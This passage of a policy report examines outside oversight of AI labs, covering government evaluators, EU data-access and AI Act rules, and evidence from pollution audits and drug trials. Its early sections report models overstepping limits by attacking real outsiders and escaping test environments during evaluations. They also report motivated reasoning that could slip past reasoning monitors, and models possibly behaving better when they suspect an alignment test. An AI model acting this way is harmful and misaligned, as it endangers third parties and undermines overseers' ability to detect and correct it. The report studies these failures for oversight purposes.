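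Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents then attacked real targets. He is right about the setup, but it doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, since the model sometimes acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

Other testers have made similar mistakes. On 30 July, five days before AISI's report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the cause was a misconfigured test environment at another organisation. Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. To find out the worst a model can do, a tester has to remove its safeguards and give it a hard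 problem. That puts the model in its most dangerous form on the tester's computers, which may be less secure than the lab's.

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring. It also asked METR, an outside organisation, to review the incident.

### Replaying the incident

AISI's researchers then investigated why Mythos 5 behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they recreated the scenario with a simulated internet. On a long task, a model's history is too long to keep in full, so software condenses it into a summary and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately,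 they asked the model whether the attack was allowed and whether it would hurt anyone.

Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample after they had added 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A developer who checked these models' values only by questioning them would have been reassured.

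Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The invalid reasons the researchers identified all favoured continuing, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". They warn that it could defeat safety monitoring, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning will find an innocent explanation there. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of the company's July incidents for this reason.

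To find out whether the problem was peculiar to one model, the researchers built 100 new simulated exercises and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% |
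| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% |

Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8's, but in AISI's exercises Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. AISI thus found a difference that Anthropic's summary of its own tests had not conveyed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because AISI designed the exercises around a failure it had already seen in that model. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room, and might have attacked more in longer runs.

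The low figures for Anthropic's newer models look encouraging, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Imagine a newer model that behaves exactly like Mythos 5 unless it suspects such a test, in which case it never attacks. If it had that suspicion in 98% of runs, its measured rate would be

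0.02 × 60% = 1.2%,

about the same as Opus 5's. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the newer models are better or only more alert. GPT-6 Astra presents a different difficulty. It stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

Better models would not remove the need for secure testing in any case. At Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 independent runs is

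1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

and Anthropic notes that testers run hacking evaluations many thousands of times.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's first response emphasized the testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of August, it also blamed its models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, it published its own assessment of what the episode revealed about the model's alignment, alongside AISI's replay.

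The two organisations worked closely on their investigations. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, which AISI is also sharing with METR. The published results show little sign that this closeness softened AISI's conclusions.

AISI was limited mainly because it could not see how Anthropic had trained the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic could look for the cause directly. While reviewing its training tasks in April, it had flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as faulty instructions or rewards that a model could win by cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic now thinks that flawed tasks it had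 failed to remove at least partly caused the incidents. An institute with access only to finished models can establish that one behaves badly, but it needs the lab's help to learn whether the next one is likely to do the same.

### Goodwill and money

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to precautions such as no internet access by default and live monitoring. Anthropic didn't say whether the pause included AISI, which does this kind of testing. The precautions are sensible, and AISI had shown why testers needed them. But unlike a restaurant dealing with a health inspector, Anthropic was able to suspend its inspectors and set the conditions for their return.

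Labs also choose which governments to favour. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to US organisations in April 2026, the only exception was AISI. Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried about being left behind. Even within the US government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model while CISA, which helps protect American computer networks, reportedly lacked it. AISI could lose this valuable access if its relations with Anthropic soured. Its August report and October replay suggest that this risk has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot know which smaller criticisms it might have dropped.

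Labs fund some of the research that AISI organises. In July 2025 the British government announced the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, and listed Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with £5.6 million. The fund does not pay for AISI's tests of models, so the tie is weaker than a fee for an evaluation would be. But AISI still shares a project with companies whose products it judges, and its test reports would be better if they mentioned this. When NIST announced CAISI's 2026 agreements, it mentioned no payment from the companies, which contribute access to their models.

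### Political direction at CAISI

CAISI is more exposed to political direction than to lab money. NIST says it works under the direction of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and serves as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and inform the government about international competition in AI. These are legitimate aims for a commerce department, but an official who is supposed to help American companies stay ahead has a reason to keep quiet about an American model's faults, particularly if a foreign rival would quote the finding.

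The appointment of CAISI's director in April 2026 shows how much depends on political leaders. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was reportedly set to take the job until the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was completing the formalities of joining. It instead chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Burns would have been testing two of his former employers, which was a reasonable argument against appointing him, but the public cannot tell whether that was why the department changed its mind.

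### The American turn of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to use powers that neither institute has under its agreements. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts what happened and calls the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

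Hashim had complained in April that no lab had to heed a government tester. Two months later, the government compelled one lab to comply, and a second complied voluntarily. A lab will find it hard to refuse a nominally voluntary request for access from a government that has just taken a competitor's products off the market. A regulator could use this power to try to stop a dangerous release, but AISI lacked it over GPT-5.5.

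But the government has not explained how it uses this power. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy about individual tests is reasonable, since the details could help an attacker or expose intelligence sources. Disclosing who decides, what standard a model has to meet, or how a company can appeal seems less likely to help an attacker.

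Without those rules, the public can learn little from a forced withdrawal. Take the invented figures used earlier, in which 30% of models have a serious flaw and a good tester catches 80% of flaws while wrongly flagging 10% of sound models. If the government withdraws exactly the models that its testers flag, a withdrawn model has a 77% chance of being flawed. Now suppose it also withdraws a third of the other models for reasons unrelated to safety. It then withdraws 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 87% of flawed models and 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 3 = 40% of sound ones, and the chance that a withdrawn model is flawed is

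0.87 × 0.3 ÷ (0.87 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 48%.

Anthropic's existing dispute with the administration gives some reason to consider the second possibility. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court. The withdrawal may still have been unrelated. The return of the models in July is just as ambiguous, because Anthropic might have fixed a fault or the government might have changed its mind.

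Secret testing with legal force could still meet the three conditions for oversight within the government. Officials can find a fault, report it to their superiors without the lab's consent, and reach someone who can stop a release. The public gets a safer model if those officials are competent and honest, but it can't check this or notice if they approve a friendly company's model and block a rival's, so it has to trust the government instead of the lab. That is some improvement because voters can remove a government, but they can hardly hold it to account for decisions they never hear about.

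Britain has roughly the opposite problem. Its institute publishes awkward findings but cannot make a company act on them. The European Union has tried to combine publication with the power to compel companies by writing some duties of access and disclosure into law. The US could publish a good deal without new legislation. A list of the models CAISI has tested, with dates and any requests for a change or delay, would reveal nothing about how to misuse them. CAISI presumably has most of that list already, since it knows it has carried out more than 40 evaluations.

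## Access required by law: European rules for platforms and AI models

Nearly all the outsiders described so far worked with the company's permission, and companies do withdraw it. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended its free data service for academics in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, the following year. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes part of the decision about access away from companies by giving researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

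The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services are on that list. It added ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. The law was written mainly with social media in mind but now covers an AI lab's best-known product, so the law's record is useful evidence of how compulsory access to AI labs might work.

### How a researcher gets the data

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. For publicly visible data, such as public posts, they apply to the platform, which vets them itself. For all other data, they apply to a regulator. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of what researchers can request through the regulator.

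The regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator appointed by each member state. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the conditions that Ireland's coordinator applies. Applicants need not live in the EU, but they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they can keep the data secure, and that they need the data, for the period requested, to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them. Those risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights and people's mental well-being. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time.

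Researchers may apply in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) stress in *Open Sesame?* that the platform cannot simply refuse. It has 15 days to ask for a change, on the ground that it does not have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to accept the change. The dispute can also go to mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may need to appeal under Irish law, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

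On paper, these terms are better than most voluntary ones. The platform cannot veto the resulting paper. Only the coordinator can end access early, and only if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. A public authority also judges any claim of trade secrecy, whereas Anthropic made that judgment itself when it redacted METR's report.

The academics who worked with Meta never solved the problem of not knowing what data existed. The law addresses this by requiring platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, though so far most of these are thin. Klinger and colleagues single out the catalogue from XNXX, a pornography site, as a good though incomplete example, and Meta's as a bad one. The Act also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by reading the word to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have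 defined in advance. For example, a researcher who wants the internal guidance given to moderators might be offered a spreadsheet of removed posts.

### The first year of requests

The route to non-public data opened on 28 October 2025, after the Commission set out the procedure in a "delegated act", a set of detailed rules made under the main law. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague that day to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

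The applicants failed to meet several conditions, including proving that they were researchers, although they worked full time at Dutch universities. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. They had also explained too little about their independence, their security, the data they needed and what they would publish. They blame themselves for most of this, and advise others to treat an application as a legal proceeding and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. But two of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work, and their failure despite that preparation suggests that few ordinary academics were likely to succeed.

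Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

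A platform receives a demand for data only after a regulator has approved the researcher, so no platform had yet needed to resist one. Public authorities and inexperienced applicants had caused the whole delay. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* had already reported that the responsible authorities repeatedly delayed the process. Its 27 data requests, sent across all the member states in 2024, produced no meaningful data, and one authority rejected requests that were not in its national language.

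Some of the caution is justified. Records of what individuals watched or wrote are intimate, and an academic supplied the data at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The funding rule is harder to defend. Klinger and colleagues point out that researchers must document their funding before they can request data, while funders usually want to know the data is available before they commit money.

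Even a smooth process would be slow compared with the pace of AI development. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited around 80 working days, the period set by the delegated act. An application about GPT-6 Astra, made when its system card came out in early September, would get an answer around Christmas, after OpenAI had produced a successor. Any dispute with the company over the data would add to the wait.

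### The fine against X

The route to public data is older and has produced more, including the only penalty so far for obstructing researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, €40 million of it for this obstruction. Marsh and Seiling (2026) reviewed the Commission's reasons in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The reasons became public because Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the document by subpoena and released it as evidence of European censorship.

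The data in dispute was posts on X that anyone could read, and that anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month could collect in bulk. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for handling researchers' applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. Three employees assessed applications, all part-time. X rejected people for being outside the EU, and it read "systemic risks in the Union" so narrowly that it could reject a study of election interference in several countries for not being exclusively about Europe.

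The Commission rejected both grounds. It required X to provide free access without undue delay and to stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping the site, which means collecting posts with their own software. Researchers have wanted the question of scraping settled for years because X has sued people for doing it. Scraping also lets researchers check the data a company provides, which matters because that data can be wrong, as Facebook's was for Social Science One.

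Enforcement was slow. The duty dates from 2023, the Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024, and X had until about mid-April 2026 to present a plan to correct the problems. That deadline fell nearly two years after the European Parliament elections of June 2024, too late for anyone who had hoped to study them on X. The fine would also be small for a company as rich as Meta, although the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

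Other platforms began accepting more applications for data without being fined. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube went from 33% to 61%. These are the companies' own figures, and they may reflect better applications as well as more willing companies. They also don't measure the quality of the data, and Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research tool "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Still, the rise suggests that a legal duty can change a company's behaviour before anyone enforces it.

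National regulators vet researchers, but the Commission enforces the rules against the largest platforms. It has opened several cases over public data and accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. The right in Article 40 is permanent in a way that Twitter's free service was not, but researchers still depend on the Commission's willingness to keep penalising American companies while American politicians attack it for doing so.

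### ChatGPT and the limits of a right to data

The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for AI services. Weller found this odd, according to Bruns. The extra duties begin four months after the company is notified, which for OpenAI means around December 2026.

The change could matter most for questions like the one OpenAI studied with MIT, whether people become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Since effects on mental well-being count as a systemic risk, a vetted researcher could ask for records of how heavy users' conversations change over time, or for a sample large enough to test how often OpenAI's automated classifiers are wrong. OpenAI would not choose the question, co-write the paper or decide when it was published. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. If OpenAI persuaded regulators that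 it covers only web searches, researchers would lose access to most of the conversations relevant to emotional dependence. Regulators may also, with good reason, protect private chats more than social media posts.

However, Article 40's right to data does not oblige companies to help researchers run experiments. Meta's partners needed the company to rearrange people's feeds, and MIT needed OpenAI to build chatbots with different voices. Data access alone would mostly produce correlations, with the same doubt about cause that weakened MIT's finding on heavy use.

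One promising way around this is to give researchers data from companies' own experiments. Companies constantly run A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. Weller says researchers asked for this data when the rules were being drawn up. It would show the effects of features the company itself thought worth testing, and the company could not have designed the tests to reassure outsiders. A regulator would probably help the field more by granting one request for this data than by granting ten requests for posts.

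Researchers would still have to understand what they received. The text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* lets regulators require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, but Article 40 gives researchers no such power. Meta's staff volunteered little even to academics co-writing papers with them, and staff who answer only because the law compels them have less reason to be helpful. METR caught Anthropic's error about its model's chain of thought by asking a follow-up question, and good follow-up questions are hard to secure through regulation.

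Article 40 also concerns a service's effects on the public. It would be little help to someone investigating whether an unreleased model had deceived its developers, which falls under a different law.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks, but it does not require them to involve outsiders.

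That requirement comes from the safety and security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025. Labs can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way, which need not include an outside evaluator.

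A lab that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To qualify, it must not score noticeably higher on relevant tests of ability, so the exception suits minor updates and smaller versions better than a new flagship.
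- The lab has looked for a qualified evaluator early on, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter more than it appears to, because few organisations qualify as evaluators and those that do are busy. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. Still, a lab that wanted to avoid scrutiny would find it awkward to claim that no one was available while METR, Apollo and others were working for its competitors.

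The lab chooses the evaluator, as it does under a voluntary agreement, but it has to explain its choice, or why it had no evaluator, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It attaches the evaluators' own reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The lab has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. A reader could learn more from METR's redacted review of Anthropic than from what the code guarantees.

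The code is stronger on research after release. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing, provided the evaluators act responsibly. A lab may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless there is an exceptional reason such as a serious increase in risk. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 gave its assessors no comparable commitments. But the code's protection covers only models already on the market, and the most worrying findings may come from unreleased models.

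Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can also examine a model if it needs to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK institute had no comparable power over GPT-5.5.

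These powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December the Commission had held the powers for only four months. The DSA's record suggests that some patience is warranted, since the fine against X came more than two years after the duty it enforced. It also suggests that if the AI Office lets labs treat the code's exceptions as routine in the first year, evaluators will find it hard to regain that access later.

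### California and New York

American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Evaluators have won a similar right from labs to describe the terms they work under, but under the California law the lab writes the description.

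As amended, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. Neither state requires labs to hire outside evaluators. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A lab can probably satisfy California's current rule on evaluators by disclosing that no outsiders tested its new model.

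## Evidence from pollution audits and drug trials on pay and publication rights

Under the EU's code of practice, a lab that brings in an outside evaluator still chooses which one, and under most voluntary agreements it also has some say over what the evaluator publishes. The AI cases cannot show how much either power changes what the public reads, because there are few of them and nobody set the terms at random. A lab with little to hide may have offered better terms. Pollution auditing and drug research are older fields with the same conflict of interest and much better measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran an experiment on who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. In medicine, researchers have compared the agreements behind hundreds of drug trials with what the published articles disclosed.

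### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting factories in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year and measures the pollutants in the factory's waste water and boiler smoke. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. An auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

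The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
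- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure false reporting, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system near the end of the second year. In both groups, they could then compare an auditor's reading with an independent one for the same pollutant at the same plant.

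The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The repeat checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Auditors seem to have written down figures that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. These figures also show how much a clean report was worth. Under the old system, 55.7% of readings really met the standard and auditors passed 84.5%. If they never failed a reading that should have passed, the share of clean readings that were false was

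28.8 ÷ 84.5 ≈ 34%.

Under the new system, 61.5% of readings met the standard and auditors passed 66.9%, which gives

5.4 ÷ 66.9 ≈ 8%.

Since 44% of readings at plants under the old system broke the limit, a clean reading there lowered the chance of a violation by only ten percentage points, compared with about thirty under the new system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. Firms that shaded their reports under the old system reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

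The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that several of the economists belong to, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which suggests stronger evidence on air pollution than the original article provides.

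The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Plants apparently cut their pollution when an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

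### What the experiment can't separate

The sample was too small to test each change alone, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would win more business even if someone checked its work. And an assigned auditor whose fee was too low couldn't afford to take the pollution samples.

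Pay for accuracy is a partial exception, because it started a year after the other changes. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at the new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This is suggestive, but the timing was not random, and something else may have changed at those plants at the start of the year. Tentative evidence also supports the repeat checks, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately if a college had recently rechecked one of their plants.

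The experiment tested a central fund for auditors together with random assignment and a real chance of getting caught, so it doesn't show that a central fund would work by itself. People might be tempted to cite it that way in debates about AI evaluators.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives officials no say over who audits whom. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, the new scheme also included a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. A blog post on development policy, *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), argues that auditing the auditors is too much work for a weak regulator, and that testing a simpler system would have been more useful. The objection has some force, since enthusiastic researchers ran the checks during the experiment and busy officials would have to run them afterwards.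 Cost is less of a problem, since Duflo and colleagues estimate it at $1,300 per plant against benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August require random assignment but leave the audit fee, and how companies pay it, to later guidelines. An auditor's tasks also include audits that a company itself assigns, which is in some tension with random assignment. Under the rules, an auditor who discloses a company's confidential information without authorisation commits professional misconduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

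### Who may publish a drug trial

Drug companies often hire academic doctors to test their products. Before a trial starts, an ethics committee approves its protocol, a detailed plan that often mentions who controls publication. Readers of the published article rarely see the protocol.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials from 1994–95. Their paper, *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, is a Danish version of a letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. In 22 of the trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, such as a right to review the paper first. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in 16 more it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published articles mentioned any of these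 terms.

The researchers found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a summary of the letter, reports sponsor ownership or approval in 61% and other constraints in 32%. The rise from 50% to 61% could easily be chance in samples this small, but there is no sign that sponsors had relaxed their control. Jonathan Gornall reported in the *BMJ* that a national drug industry body responded by attacking the researchers' integrity and formally accusing them of scientific misconduct. A larger study in three other countries later found much the same.

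*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covered 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. An agreement about publication was mentioned in 456 protocols, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company the right to veto papers or at least review them. Only 39 let the academics publish without restrictions. The other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers could not obtain.

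For 268 published trials, they could compare the protocol with the article.

| What the article said about publication rights | Articles | Protocol let the company veto or review papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 197 | 177 (90%) |
| The company could veto or review papers | 46 | 45 (98%) |
| No constraints | 25 | 18 (72%) |

Overall, 90% of these trials had a protocol that restricted publication, so readers could not assume that authors were free to publish just because an article mentioned no restrictions. Even when authors implied that they were free to publish, the protocol restricted them more often than not.

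These figures overstate how often companies could block a paper. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count vetoes and rights of review separately, but combined them because the wording was so ambiguous. Some of the 18 sets of authors may reasonably have thought that a right to comment was no constraint. The researchers didn't ask whether any company had used its rights, and practice may have improved since 2003.

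Companies left publication unrestricted far more often when academics were in charge. They did so in 25 of the 39 trials where academics took formal responsibility and the company supplied drugs or other support, but in only 14 of the 417 trials they sponsored themselves. Academics may have more bargaining power when they run the trial, or companies may care less about trials they don't run.

Universities could get better terms, but only if nearly all of them insist. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85% of 107 US medical schools said they would refuse a contract that let the sponsor revise the paper or decide whether to publish. The other 15% would accept one, so a company that wants this power can take its trial to them.

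### How sponsorship affects the results

In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that compiles reviews of medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review pooled evidence from 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. There was too little evidence to draw a conclusion about harmful side effects.

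Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of research quality, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, a bias that a reader who judged the studies only by their methods would have missed.

The Cochrane comparison does not rule out the possibility that companies sponsor trials of better drugs or test them against weaker rivals, either of which would produce favourable results without any distortion. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addresses this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone paid for, but in only one of three others. With so few trials, a gap at least that large would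 arise by chance about 12% of the time, so this example is weak evidence on its own. But across the whole dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

Unpublished trials seem to account for most of that difference, roughly 50% to 90% depending on how many one assumes exist. When a drug did badly in its maker's own trial, the results were less likely to be published. Differences in trial design, such as dosage or the severity of patients' illness, explain only about 4%, although that estimate is very imprecise and covers only the differences Oostrom could observe. A company could therefore run sound trials and still end up with a misleading published record.

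### Registration and its limits

The main remedy for unpublished trials is registration. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers who want to publish a trial in its journals to register it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Anyone can then see that the trial took place and ask what happened to it. If the entry also names the outcomes in advance, it has the same benefit as the plans that Meta's academic partners preregistered.

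Registration appears to have helped. Oostrom finds that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005 and was smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones, though the second result is only marginally significant. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, and a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results, so the decline can't all be attributed to registration. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani study drug trials that companies run before approval. Among those not registered in advance, they find a suspicious jump in the distribution of results, a common sign of selective reporting.

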